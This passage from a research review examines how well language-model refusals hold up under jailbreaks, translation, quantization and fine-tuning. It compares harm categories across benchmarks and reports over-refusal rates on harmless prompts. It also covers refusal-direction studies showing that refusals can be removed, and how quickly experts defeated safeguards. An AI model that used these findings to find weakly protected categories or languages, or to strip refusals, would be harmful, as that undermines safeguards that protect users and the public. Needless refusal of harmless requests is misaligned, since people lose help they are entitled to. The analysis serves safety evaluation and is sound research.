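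A finer breakdown seems to give more support to the claim about emphasis. The 41 of 76 crime types that earlier benchmarks did not cover significantly scored higher under attack than the familiar ones. If developers concentrate on the harms that public benchmarks test, the familiar crimes would have had more alignment training. But the less familiar types may also have scored higher without an attack, and each type has only 4 to 20 questions. Tseng and colleagues also single out human trafficking and imprisonment, on which GPT-3.5 averaged 5 under three strong attacks. These two types hardly stand out, because the same model averaged 4.5 to 4.9 under those attacks for crimes against people, property and society in general.

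No type of harm ranks consistently across all these tests. Biology was the best protected in the institute's times but among the worst protected in FORTRESS. The closest thing to a pattern is that refusals tend to be weaker for crimes that resemble ordinary office or programming work. Embezzlement was among the highest-scoring crimes in LJ-Bench, and malware and data breaches often scored highly in the open models it tested. Refusals about fraud and cyberattacks also weakened more than most after further fine-tuning. In FORTRESS, though, financial crime is at most four points riskier than political violence, and in Mixtral it is slightly safer.

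The benchmarks' categories differ too much for a stricter comparison. For example, FORTRESS leaves out offensive hacking, while LJ-Bench classifies it as a crime against property. SORRY-Bench, which Fraser and colleagues used to test fine-tuned models, has too few requests for each type of harm to rank types with similar results.

### Filters and missing knowledge

Besides alignment training, developers can use a separate classifier to block dangerous requests and answers, or remove dangerous material from the pretraining text so that the model never learns it. Only alignment training bears directly on whether heavily trained safety behaviours survive better than lightly trained ones, but most tests of deployed systems measure the combined effect of these methods.

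A classifier can create a large gap in attack success between two types of harm even when the model's own refusals are equally fragile for both. Suppose an attack makes a model comply with half of all harmful requests, whether they concern biology or fraud. If a classifier that covers only biology misses 2% of the dangerous answers, the attack succeeds on 1% of the biology requests and 50% of the fraud requests. Without the classifier, both rates would be 50%.

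LJ-Bench shows that a stricter safety filter can lower a model's scores under attack without any retraining. Tseng and colleagues ran Gemini 1.0 Pro with two settings of its filter. The stricter setting lowered the average score under attack from 3.4 to 2.9, and under one attack from 3.5 to 2.2, but it made almost no difference against the strongest attacks.

The AI Security Institute says developers may design a monitoring model to counter only one type of malicious request, which leaves other types much more accessible. Davies attributes the gap between five hours and ten minutes to companies' dedicated investment in defending against a subset of misuse requests, which can mean separate classifiers or additional training. The institute also credits recent progress on biological misuse to several added layers of protection, including a safety training technique from OpenAI and real-time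 classifiers from Anthropic. It doesn't estimate how much each contributed, so the thirtyfold gap could come largely from training, largely from classifiers, or from both.

The six-hour figure for GPT-5.5 has the same problem. The model's system card lists safety training as one of several safeguards against cyber misuse, alongside a conversation monitor, enforcement against individual users and trust-based access. An attacker who took six hours to get past all of these may have spent only minutes on the trained refusals.

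Anyone who holds a model's weights can test it without monitors, but can also remove the refusals themselves with little effort. The institute's experts needed only 20 minutes to get past an open model's safeguards. Because they could have used the weights to do so, that short time doesn't measure how well the refusals resist adversarial prompts.

The five models in the FORTRESS table are also open. If they ran without monitors, their small gaps between types of harm would be consistent with classifiers causing most of biology's extra protection. The gaps could also be small because the selection of successful prompts hid a real difference. A developer could test these explanations by switching off the classifiers on one model and measuring how long experts' attacks take for each type of harm.

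A model trained without harmful material may comply with a harmful request but lack the knowledge to fulfil it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered text on dual-use biology, which can serve both medicine and weapons, from the pretraining data. The resulting models kept their general abilities and showed little of the dangerous knowledge even after up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning intended to restore it. This may not hold for every kind of model. In October 2026, the AI Security Institute found that filtering was effective and selective for open-weight protein models, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning.

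A benchmark that scores how dangerous answers are would rate a model as well protected if it knew too little to give dangerous ones, even if it never refused. This can happen with small models. Tseng and colleagues checked whether it explained the scores of Gemma-2B, which were unusually low for its size. Between 63% and 92% of its answers scored 1, depending on the attack, and the answers that did get through were as specific as those of larger models. The researchers conclude that its low scores came mainly from refusal. Few studies make this check, and none of those above makes it separately for each type of harm.

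### Requests that developers may want answered

Models rarely refuse some types of harmful request because the same requests are often legitimate. *AIR-BENCH 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) contains 5,694 prompts covering 314 risks named in government regulations and company policies. One prompt gives a bank customer's credit score, income and debts, and asks the model to decide on a $50,000 loan. Most of the 22 models tested gave such decisions without warning users against relying on them.

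Overall refusal rates in that test ran from 15% for DBRX Instruct to 89% for Claude 3 Sonnet. These models are long out of date, so their rates are weak evidence about current ones, but the problem with the loan prompt remains. A bank employee could ask the same question and check the answer before acting on it. OpenAI's usage policy, which Tseng and colleagues reprint, forbids tailored legal, medical or financial advice only "without review by a qualified professional" and disclosure that AI helped. A model can't tell from the prompt whether anyone will review its answer. Zeng and colleagues accept that refusing everything in their benchmark may not be ideal.

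The trained behaviour for requests about loans and medical questions may be to answer. A developer could have included thousands of examples of these requests, most of which teach the model to help. The model would then be heavily trained on them but seldom refuse, so an attack would have little refusal behaviour to remove. It would be wrong to classify this training as light or the resulting behaviour as fragile.

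The AI Security Institute suggests that types of misuse with fewer harmless applications may be easier to defend against, because a developer can block more requests without losing useful ones. Biology appears to be one of these types, so developers may both train harder on it and set a stricter threshold for refusing, and either could make refusals more robust. Still, safeguards can be hard to defeat even where there are many legitimate uses. Security professionals ask many of the same questions as hackers, and OpenAI says GPT-5.5's safeguards are meant to preserve legitimate uses, yet the institute's experts needed six hours to defeat its safeguards against hacking.

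The choice of benchmark questions also makes it harder to tell which types of harm models keep refusing. Zeng and colleagues compared three earlier benchmarks with their own list of 45 broader risk categories and found that none of the three covered automated decisions. One of the three, by Qi and colleagues, omits some types of request because models already mostly complied with them, which makes refusals look more uniform than they are.

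Other benchmarks include questions that hardly count as harmful. Tseng and colleagues assume the worst intentions behind every question. One of their questions, meant to probe cryptocurrency mining on other people's machines, is about which operating systems are typical in places with powerful computers, such as research labs. Three language models scored the same answer to it 2, 3 and 4. If questions about property crime are more often like this, that could explain why models answered so many of them without any attack.

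FORTRESS pairs each of its 500 harmful prompts with a harmless one on the same subject, which helps to separate a strict refusal threshold from an ability to tell the two apart. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest risk score of the 26 models, 14.1, but it also refused 21.8% of the harmless prompts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused only 3.8% of them and had a risk score of 40.3. Most of the difference between these two models looks like a looser threshold. Claude Sonnet 4 with extended thinking refused 4.0% of the harmless prompts and had a risk score of 19.6, so it was better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones.

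Comparing refusals of harmless prompts across types of harm could show whether a category is robust or merely has a low threshold for refusal. Llama 3.1 405B has the same risk score, 22.3, for political violence and financial crime, but it refused 13 of the 188 harmless prompts about crime and finance and only 4 of the 132 about political violence. It may protect equally well against financial crime but refuse more harmless requests from ordinary users, though 17 refusals in total are too few to be sure.

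## Whether the order of categories carries over to other languages

Translating a harmful request changes the wording but keeps the meaning, so it tests which of the two a model has learned to refuse. Because most safety data are in English, comparing languages also helps test whether heavily trained refusals survive better, for example whether quantization damages refusals more in Korean than in English. None of the studies below counts training examples by language or type of harm. They assume that English had the most alignment training, which is a reasonable guess, but English usually dominates pretraining too, so sturdier refusals in English may not be due to alignment training.

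Early results suggested that refusals were tied to English. In 2023, Deng and colleagues released MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts in English and nine other languages, and found models less safe in languages with little training text. The same year, Yong and colleagues reported that prompts in such languages could jailbreak GPT-4. *AlbanianLLMSafety* (2026) cites the GPT-4 result as evidence that safety alignment implicitly centres on English.

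Recent tests find smaller and less regular gaps between languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise by government AI safety institutes, whose annotators judged two open models' answers in ten languages. Safety in every language was within about 10 to 15% of the English result. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports MultiJail tests of 16 commercial models, most of them small. English was the least safe language for six of the 16. xAI's Grok models gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of the English prompts but only 12.3% of the Bengali ones, and failure to understand Bengali explained almost none of the difference.

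### The order of categories in five languages

Friedrich, Tedeschi and colleagues (2024) break down their results by category in detail in *LLMs Lost in Translation*. Their benchmark, M-ALERT, has about 15,000 machine-translated or original prompts in each of five languages, sorted into 32 categories. They examined ten models closely and used the classifier Llama Guard 3 to judge the answers.

Most of these models gave safe answers nearly 100% of the time in most categories, which makes losses hard to compare. Cohere's Command R, with 32 billion parameters, is more informative because it gave safe answers less often. The table shows its percentage of safe answers in nine of the categories.

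| Category | English | German | Spanish | French | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hatred of poor people | 100 | 98 | 96 | 99 | 99 |
| Hatred of disabled people | 99 | 98 | 95 | 95 | 97 |
| Hatred of ethnic groups | 97 | 93 | 90 | 92 | 93 |
| Tax fraud | 100 | 95 | 84 | 95 | 87 |
| Biological weapons | 98 | 91 | 92 | 94 | 89 |
| Kidnapping | 91 | 80 | 60 | 88 | 68 |
| Theft | 90 | 80 | 80 | 85 | 78 |
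| Drugs | 87 | 84 | 75 | 84 | 79 |
| Propaganda | 35 | 31 | 47 | 46 | 51 |
| All 32 categories | 92 | 87 | 85 | 88 | 86 |

The order of categories largely carries over, with rank correlations with English of 0.84 for German and 0.79 for Italian across nearly all 32 categories. Hateful content was among the safest categories in every language, both for this model and for almost all the others. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that this reflects the large amount of earlier research on toxic language, which is another rough proxy for training emphasis. Hatred of disabled people was also among the safest categories, although disabled people were among the least protected groups under MiJaBench's attacks.

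However, the categories that were safer in English did not clearly lose less safety in other languages. In Command R's ten safest English categories, unsafe answers rose from an average of 1.3% in English to about 6.4% in Italian. In its ten least safe categories, they rose from 18.7% to 25.7%. The least safe categories lost more in percentage points (7 against 5), but the safest lost about four times as much in log-odds. The German results show the same reversal, so whether the more emphasised categories hold up better again depends on the measure.

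### Failures confined to one category and one language

Llama 3 8B gave safe answers to all the English requests about tax fraud, but to only 67.7% of the Italian ones. In one of these, the user asks how to claim a deduction without qualifying for it or getting caught. The rate was 93% in German, 97% in Spanish and 99% in French, so a general weakness outside English can't explain the Italian result. The next version, Llama 3.1 8B, gave safe answers to 99.7% of the same Italian requests.

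Llama 3.1 had the opposite problem with propaganda: 96.5% of its German answers were safe, but only 55% of its English answers were. For example, it wrote a fake news article about Donald Trump when asked in English but declined when asked in German. Friedrich and colleagues checked by hand and concluded that neither the translations nor the classifier caused the difference.

Propaganda was also the main exception to the ten models' tendency to answer more safely in English. On average, 61% of the English answers to propaganda requests were safe, compared with 69 to 79% in the other four languages. Developers also do most of their helpfulness training in English, which might make a model more willing to write propaganda in English, but the study did not test this.

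Even a model with similar safety rates in every language can fail on different prompts in each. QwQ-32B gave safe answers about 97 to 98% of the time in each of the five languages, but only 89.4% of prompts got either safe answers in all five or unsafe answers in all five. If the model had failed on the same few prompts in every language, that figure would have been close to 100%.

### What English preference training carries over

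Some trained restraint transfers to other languages without any examples in them. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, applied DPO to models that had only been pretrained, using 24,576 English pairs. Each pair contained a toxic and a non-toxic continuation of the same text, with the non-toxic one preferred. The researchers then gave the models about 1,000 prompts in each of 17 languages and sampled 25 short continuations per prompt. The table shows how often at least one of the 25 was toxic, averaged over the languages.

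| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT, 1.3 billion parameters | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM, 1.7 billion | 45.6% | 6.3% |
| BLOOM, 7.1 billion | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 55.5% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya-23, 8 billion | 56.8% | 23.2% |

The reductions were probably smaller in the larger models because of the training method. The researchers updated all the weights of the two smallest models, but for the larger ones they trained only a small set of added weights, less than 2% of the total. Training also made every model's text somewhat less fluent.

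To explain the transfer, Li and colleagues looked for the neurons in mGPT that promote toxic words. They trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic English text from the model's internal state, found the 100 neurons whose output best matched what the classifier detected, and kept the 36 that were active when the model continued toxic English prompts. Some of these neurons raised the probability of related words in several languages at once. When the researchers lowered the activity of all 36, average toxicity across the 17 languages fell from 0.175 to 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1. English preference training also made these neurons respond less to toxic prompts in every language.

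Transfer was weaker for languages whose internal representations in the model were less similar to those of English. The researchers measured this similarity by checking how often the English representation closest to that of a sentence in another language had the same meaning. Accuracy on this test correlated at 0.73 with the percentage reduction in toxicity. Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech benefited least and had the least pretraining text of the 17 languages. Pretraining can therefore determine how far alignment training reaches, even when none of the alignment data are in the languages being compared.

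This experiment changed the training and measured the effect in the same models, but it treated toxicity as a single category. Avoiding toxic words also transfers between languages more easily than refusing harmful requests does, and Li and colleagues contrast their result with earlier findings that refusals transfer poorly.

The difference between languages may lie in how well models recognise harm. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) describes an earlier study of 13 languages, in which the internal direction that produces refusal in one safety-trained language also worked in the others. But the models were often poor at separating harmful requests from harmless ones outside English. A model may therefore be able to refuse in Korean but fail to recognise that a Korean request is harmful. The 2026 paper itself found that the direction transferred unevenly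 between less common languages, depending on how well aligned the source language was.

### Quantization in English, Korean and Arabic

If refusals in less-covered languages have thinner margins, quantization, which rounds a model's weights, should damage those refusals more than refusals in well-covered languages. Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto tested three models on MultiJail in English, Korean and Arabic in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026). They ran each prompt three times, and another language model classified the answers as safe, unsafe or invalid (nonsensical or irrelevant). The table gives the percentage of safe answers before quantization, after quantization with two 4-bit methods (GPTQ and AWQ), and with the researchers' proposed repair.

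| Model | Language | Original | GPTQ | AWQ | AWQ with protected weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | English | 92.9 | 93.4 | 93.7 | 92.5 |
| | Korean | 50.9 | 43.9 | 45.3 | 54.5 |
| | Arabic | 57.1 | 55.8 | 56.0 | 62.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | English | 83.3 | 78.7 | 80.6 | 90.3 |
| | Korean | 15.2 | 6.9 | 9.6 | 66.1 |
| | Arabic | 31.9 | 15.3 | 24.7 | 89.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | English | 87.1 | 87.0 | 87.7 | 88.6 |
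| | Korean | 81.3 | 74.5 | 80.2 | 90.1 |
| | Arabic | 81.4 | 72.3 | 77.6 | 89.1 |

Scores fell more in Korean and Arabic than in English for every model under both 4-bit methods, whether measured in percentage points or log-odds. Qwen is the clearest case, because its scores in the three languages started fairly close together. GPTQ lowered them by 7 points in Korean and 9 in Arabic, but by almost nothing in English. Some of the smaller changes could be chance, such as Qwen's one-point fall in Korean under AWQ, which is well within the variation between runs.

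Llama's results in Korean are harder to interpret. Even before quantization, 58% of its answers were invalid, and GPTQ raised this to 72%. The share of unsafe answers fell from 26% to 21%, so its loss was mainly in the ability to write sensible replies. Gemma's loss in Korean was more clearly one of safety, since GPTQ raised its share of unsafe answers from 41% to 47%.

The repair, called Critical Weight Protection, keeps the weights that matter most for safety and fairness at 16 bits and rounds only the rest. Each weight gets a safety score:

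score = I_safe − β × I_gen

For each weight, I_safe is the average squared gradient of the model's loss on a set of harmful requests, which measures how strongly the loss responds to a small change in the weight. I_gen is the same quantity for ordinary instructions, and the constant β was 1 in the main experiments. A weight scores highly if it matters much more for safety than for general ability. Al Hakim and colleagues added a similar score for fairness, based on pairs of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences, and protected the 60% of weights with the highest totals.

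With the protected 60% of the weights at 16 bits and the other 40% at 4, the average is 11.2 bits per weight, so the method gives up more than half of the memory saving. The researchers also tried protecting 40% and 20%, but reported those results only for English tests.

The repair closed the gap between languages in Qwen and nearly closed it between English and Arabic in Llama. In Gemma, Korean remained 38 points below English, compared with 42 before quantization. The harmful requests used for scoring were in English, so the gains in Korean and Arabic fit the idea that languages share the weights that matter for safety.

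But preserving weights can't fully explain why Llama's safe answers in Korean rose from 15% in the original model to 66%. A partly rounded model should fall between the original and the fully rounded version. Perhaps rounding only the less safety-critical weights pushed the model towards refusal, much as rounding did in one of Kaya's Llama copies. The repaired models still followed ordinary English instructions well, but the study included no harmless requests in Korean or Arabic, so it can't rule out needless refusals in those languages. It also didn't break down the MultiJail results by type of harm.

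### Whether weak categories lose most

Zhang and colleagues separate a general effect of language from effects on particular prompts. They model the probability of a safe answer as

P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

Here θ is the model's overall safety and δ adjusts it for the language. The prompt's difficulty in English is β (unrelated to the β in the repair method), the general difficulty of the language is γ, and any extra difficulty for this prompt in this language is τ. The factor α measures how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. If translation weakened every category equally, δ and γ would account for the whole effect, and τ would not differ between categories.

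They report that the prompts with the highest τ tend to concern theft, property crime and weapons more than abstract harms such as discrimination. But the result for theft depends heavily on one prompt about hot-wiring a car. Seven of the 15 highest values come from that prompt, each in a different language, and the Bengali translation asks instead how to warm a car. Among the 100 highest values, those for theft average 4.0, compared with 2.2 for discrimination. Without the seven hot-wiring values, the theft average falls to about 2.1.

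Language and type of harm together explain only 8.2% of the variation in τ. The rest is specific to individual prompts, and translation quality explains little of it, despite a few severe translation errors. Knowing that a request concerns weapons and is in Swahili therefore doesn't help much in predicting whether it will be unusually hard to refuse.

The joint exercise by the safety institutes gives mixed evidence. Protection against jailbreaks was the weakest of its five categories and fell further outside English, to about 50% in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili for at least one model. The weakest category therefore seems to have lost the most, although a jailbreak is a method of attack and not a type of harm. But privacy protection was weaker in English than in the best other language, by about 8 points in one model and 14 in the other. MiJaBench also gives no sign that weak groups lose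 the most, since the gaps between its groups were narrower in Portuguese.

Translated benchmarks also inherit their types of harm from the English source, as *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) points out, so they can't measure how models handle local scams or insults with no English counterpart. English safety data are especially likely to have missed these harms.

On present evidence, switching from English to another language reduces safety more in some categories than in others, but the categories that are weakest in English do not consistently lose the most. A category that is safe in English will usually be among the safer ones in another language, mainly because it starts from a higher level. How much safety it loses depends more on the model, language and prompt than on how safe it was in English.

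## Whether training on one category protects the others

Unequal alignment data do less harm if training a model against one kind of abuse also makes it refuse others. Some experiments found that protection spreads this way, but in others, training against one bias made a model worse on another. Nearly all of these experiments measured behaviour soon after training, so they don't show how much protection a category with little training data loses when someone later compresses or retrains the model.

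### One concept of harm or separate triggers

Suppose a model is trained on many examples to refuse requests for abuse of Black people, Jews and Muslims, but sees no examples about Roma people. If it has learned a general concept of abuse, it should refuse requests for abuse of Roma people about as often as it does for the other groups. If it has learned a separate trigger for each group, it should refuse requests for abuse of Roma people about as often as it did before training.

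Each category's margin could also have two parts, one that all safety examples help to widen and one that only the category's own examples widen. Suppose the category's own part is 1.5 for a heavily trained category and 0.5 for a lightly trained one, and rounding adds noise of 1. The flip formula Φ(−m/s) predicts that the two categories lose 7% and 31% of their refusals if nothing is shared, but 0.1% and 2.3% if a shared part adds 1.5 to both margins. Heavier training still helps, but the shared part shrinks the gap from 24 percentage points to 2. A category with no examples of its own would lose half its refusals without the shared part and 7% with it.

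However, a perturbation that damages whatever the refusals share would weaken all of them at once, and the categories with the smallest margins would fail first.

### Leaving a group out of training

Brito and colleagues directly tested whether training on some categories protects others. They trained Llama 3.2 1B with DPO on prompts from MiJaBench, using refusals by Gemini as the preferred answers and answers in which the model had complied as the rejected ones. For one version, they removed all prompts about Native Americans from the training data. For another, they removed the prompts that present hatred as an exercise in logic, the attack that worked best on this model. They then tested each version on the kind of prompt it had not seen.

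| Left out of training | Defense rate before | Defense rate after | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native Americans | 32% | 73% | 41 | 1.7 |
| Hatred as an exercise in logic | 6% | 39% | 33 | 2.3 |

Both gains are evidence against purely separate triggers, because a model with one trigger per group should not improve on a group missing from its training.

However, the refusals may have spread because the test prompts resembled the training prompts, rather than because the model learned a concept of harm. The prompts about Native Americans used the same four attacks and the same kinds of fictional setting as the training prompts, and one language model wrote them all, so a model that refused anything in that style would also have done well. The version trained without the logic attack had still seen every group, so it could have learned to refuse any request that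 mentions a minority. Leaving out a group and an attack together would have been a harder test.

Harmless prompts would also have exposed such shortcuts, but MiJaBench has none. Brito and colleagues didn't check how the training affected the model's other abilities or whether the new refusals would survive a later perturbation such as quantization.

The conditions also made it easier for protection to spread between groups. Several other ethnic groups stayed in the training data, and Native Americans started with close to average protection. Refusals might carry over less easily from ethnic groups to disabled people. Llama 3.2 1B also had unusually small gaps between groups for a model that refuses so often. Without a defense rate for the groups that stayed in training, it is unclear how much of their protection spread to the group left out.

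Brito and colleagues see no conflict between these results and their claim that existing models memorise which groups to protect, because the claim concerns what models have learned from developers' training, while the experiment concerns what a small model can learn. Differences in the mix of training examples might explain why the results seem at odds with the claim. When abuse of a dozen groups appears in otherwise similar prompts, no single group's name helps the model much in deciding what to refuse, so it has to rely on something the prompts share. If most of a developer's examples concern two or three groups, the model may be able to rely on those groups' names alone.

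But spreading could also raise every group's protection and leave the gaps as wide as before. In that case, the gaps in existing models would not be evidence of memorising. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it doesn't compare the gaps before and after training.

Safety training on some types of harm does not seem to protect against all others. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026), which fine-tuned some models on a single type of harm, left copyright out of its test of 240 harmful requests because even models with full safety training did badly on it. The study suggests that its training data probably lacked good examples about copyright. If so, extensive training on other harms did not make up for the lack of those examples.

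### What refusals share inside a model

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues (2024) found early evidence that refusal relies on a single mechanism. They compared chat models' internal states on harmful and harmless instructions and took the average difference, which is a direction in the space of possible states. In each model, removing this direction stopped most refusals of harmful instructions, and adding it caused the model to refuse harmless ones. If all refusals depend on one direction, training on any category might strengthen refusal in the others.

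Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) complicated this finding in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. They calculated a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, help with crimes and questions that lack necessary information. They then compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are unrelated. In Gemma-2-9B, typical values were only 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to 0. The directions for harmful requests were more similar to one another than to the rest.

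Yet strengthening any of the 11 directions had much the same effect on how often the model refused, for both harmful and harmless requests. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced, such as citing a policy or asking for missing details. The refusal rates may have been similar partly because the interventions were strong enough to push them close to their maximum. In the other test, suppressing the safety direction removed most refusals of harmful requests, but the model still refused about 30 to 50% of requests that were unclear or beyond its abilities. Refusals of different harms therefore seem to share a mechanism that other refusals only partly use.

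Joad and colleagues also broke the internal states down into simpler features. They found a core shared by many kinds of refusal, plus a long tail of features specific to particular styles or subjects. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports a result consistent with this. After researchers altered a component tied to one category of refusal in the same model, it still refused but worded its refusal differently.

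Models may recognise harm separately from refusing it. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes two findings from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each produce refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that models encode harmfulness separately from refusal, so a jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the internal signal of harm remains.

The internal state used to measure refusal also contains information about the type of harm. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) trained a simple classifier to identify ten types of harm from that state. The classifier ranked a prompt of the right type above one of another type between 89% of the time (for harassment) and 97% of the time (for identity hate), where chance is 50%. But the average was already 90% at the first layer, before the model had done much processing, so the classifier may mostly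 have picked up on vocabulary. The result doesn't show that each type of harm has its own refusal mechanism.

Models also seem to use the same mechanism to comply with different types of harmful request. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) tested this by pruning weights chosen using one type of harmful request, then checking how the model responded to another type, with any overlapping examples removed.

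These studies suggest that refusals of different harms share much of the same internal mechanism, while recognition of harm may vary more by category. If so, more training on racism would do little to protect women unless it also fixed the failure to recognize misogyny that Wang and Song found. None of the studies of model internals measured how much training each category had received, or compared how much refusal rates fell in each category after quantization or further fine-tuning.

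### Training on gender alone

Two studies of social bias targeted one category and measured the effect on others. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das, 2026) applied DPO to three chat models using only BBQ questions about men and women. Half of the 3,847 training questions were ambiguous, so the preferred answer was that the text doesn't say. The other half supplied the facts, so the preferred answer was usually the person those facts identified. The researchers then tested the models on 961 other gender questions and on all the questions about nine other attributes.

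Overall accuracy rose for every attribute in every model, by an average of 14.5 points in Mistral, 7.6 in Llama and 3.7 in Qwen. Most of the gain came from questions that supply the facts. The table shows the percentage-point change in how often the models correctly declined to guess on ambiguous questions.

| Attribute | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (trained) | +10.8 | +19.8 | +0.6 |
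| Race | +6.6 | +11.6 | +1.5 |
| Nationality | +4.2 | +3.3 | +3.1 |
| Transgender identity | +4.4 | +3.9 | +0.7 |
| Age | +1.9 | +6.4 | +8.4 |
| Religion | +0.9 | +2.4 | +2.8 |
| Disability | +2.2 | −4.0 | +4.2 |
| Socioeconomic status | +0.9 | −0.8 | +1.2 |
| Sexual orientation | −0.2 | −5.6 | −0.2 |
| Physical appearance | −11.0 | −14.3 | −2.4 |

(The paper prints +13.7 for transgender identity and −2.1 for sexual orientation in Qwen, but two of its starting values conflict with its other tables. The figures here are recalculated from those tables.)

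After training with no examples about race, all three models showed more restraint about race and less about physical appearance. In Llama, the gap between the best and worst attributes grew from 33 points to 46. The losses would be unexpected if the models had learned a general concept of fairness, as would the gains if they had learned separate triggers.

The losses may have less to do with bias than the paper's term "bias spillover" suggests. Llama's accuracy on questions about physical appearance rose from 68% to 88% when the question supplied the facts, but fell from 58% to 43% when it was ambiguous. Llama seems to have become more willing to name someone, which training had rewarded on half of the questions. Paraschou and colleagues measured accuracy but not the direction of the errors, so the extra wrong answers could have favoured either person.

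The accuracy figures also overstate Mistral's fall, because they leave out answers in the wrong format, which were common before training. They show a fall of 11 percentage points, but correct answers as a share of all 788 ambiguous questions about appearance fell by 7.6.

Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, found that improvements spread even less to untargeted categories. They ran 160 experiments, applying four debiasing methods to ten models and targeting gender, race, religion or profession each time. They tested each debiased model on all four categories with StereoSet, in which a model chooses between a stereotyped, an anti-stereotyped and an irrelevant sentence. The score for the targeted category improved significantly in 20.6% of the experiments. The score got significantly worse in 31.5% of the 480 tests on other categories.

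Their score combines two things:

score = L × min(S, 100 − S) ÷ 50

L is the percentage of items on which the model prefers a relevant sentence to the irrelevant one, and S is the percentage on which it prefers the stereotype to its opposite. A model can therefore lose points by becoming less coherent, even if it doesn't become more biased. This probably explains some of the drop, since the methods lowered the average score even for some of the categories they targeted, by 1.7 points for race and 3.2 for profession.

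The study also provides little evidence about alignment training in particular. One method adds an instruction to the prompt, two alter the model's internal activity as it runs, and only one changes its weights. Some of the ten models had no alignment training. The large swings that Chand and colleagues report for religion could also be partly chance, because that category had only 78 test items.

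### Repairs that raise the average and repairs that narrow gaps

If protection spreads only partly, the obvious fix is to add training examples for neglected categories. Brito and colleagues present their DPO experiment as a step towards this, but it showed a gain for one omitted group and did not show that the gap between groups narrowed. Their method may even reproduce the imbalance, because training pairs could come only from prompts that Gemini had refused, and Gemini refused English prompts about Black people about twice as often as those about physically disabled people. Unless the researchers balanced the numbers afterwards, there were probably fewer pairs about physically disabled people.

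*Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) examines which safety examples to mix in when fine-tuning a model further. Refusal examples worked particularly well, perhaps because they give a clear signal. The study does not draw finer distinctions within types of harm, which it leaves to future work. Neither experiment shows that rebalancing the data makes protection more equal.

#### A penalty for treating paired sentences differently

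Fair-GPTQ, the method that Proskurina and colleagues propose, changes how quantization chooses the rounded weights. Standard GPTQ tries to keep each layer's output close to the original. Fair-GPTQ does this for pairs of sentences, one that expresses a stereotype and one that contradicts it, and adds a penalty. For each layer it treats this way, it minimises

‖WX₀ − W′X₀‖² + ‖WX₁ − W′X₁‖² + α‖W′(X₀ − X₁)‖²

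W and W′ are the original and rounded weights, and X₀ and X₁ are the layer's inputs for the two sentences. The last term is a penalty that grows with the difference between the rounded layer's outputs for the two sentences, and α, usually 0.1, sets its strength. When the researchers paired unrelated sentences instead, bias did not fall, so the benefit depends on how the sentences are paired.

Fair-GPTQ worked best on Mistral-7B-Instruct. On UnQover's unanswerable questions, the model's share of correct "unknown" answers was 36% before quantization, 33% after standard GPTQ and 59% after Fair-GPTQ. With Fair-GPTQ, the share also rose in four of the five other models in the main comparison and fell slightly in one. The table shows Mistral's results in more detail.

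| Subject of question | Standard GPTQ | Fair-GPTQ in the lowest tenth of layers | Fair-GPTQ in all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 41.3% | 34.1% | 72.7% |
| Race | 35.1% | 20.7% | 59.4% |
| Religion | 31.4% | 33.4% | 57.8% |
| Nationality | 25.4% | 13.8% | 45.6% |

Every category gained when Fair-GPTQ was applied to all layers, but the gap between gender and nationality grew from 16 points to 27. The gap also grew in log-odds, from 0.7 to 1.2, so the widening isn't just an effect of the measure.

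Applying the method only to the lowest layers improved results for religion but worsened them for the other three categories. This suggests that restraint about different groups depends on partly different layers, as would be expected if the triggers were separate. In another model, OPT-6.7B, bias on BBQ questions that supply the facts fell for nationality, religion and gender but rose for disability and race.

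Here too, the category with the most sentence pairs did not gain the most protection, although these pairs guided the rounding rather than the alignment training. Chand and colleagues took the pairs from half of StereoSet's development data. In that half, 976 items concern race, 242 gender and 78 religion. Yet Mistral's accuracy rose by 24 points for race, 31 for gender and 26 for religion.

#### Keeping a rounded model close to its aligned version

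Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, use the difference between a model before and after alignment training. (PTQ stands for post-training quantization.) Before rounding, their method adjusts the scale and orientation of the weights to minimise

loss = KL(aligned ‖ rounded) − α × KL(pretrained ‖ rounded)

KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Minimising the loss keeps the rounded model's next-token probabilities close to the aligned model's and pushes them away from the pretrained model's. The push applies only to the 500 tokens whose probabilities alignment changed most, which keeps the method stable. The method uses ordinary text and needs no safety examples.

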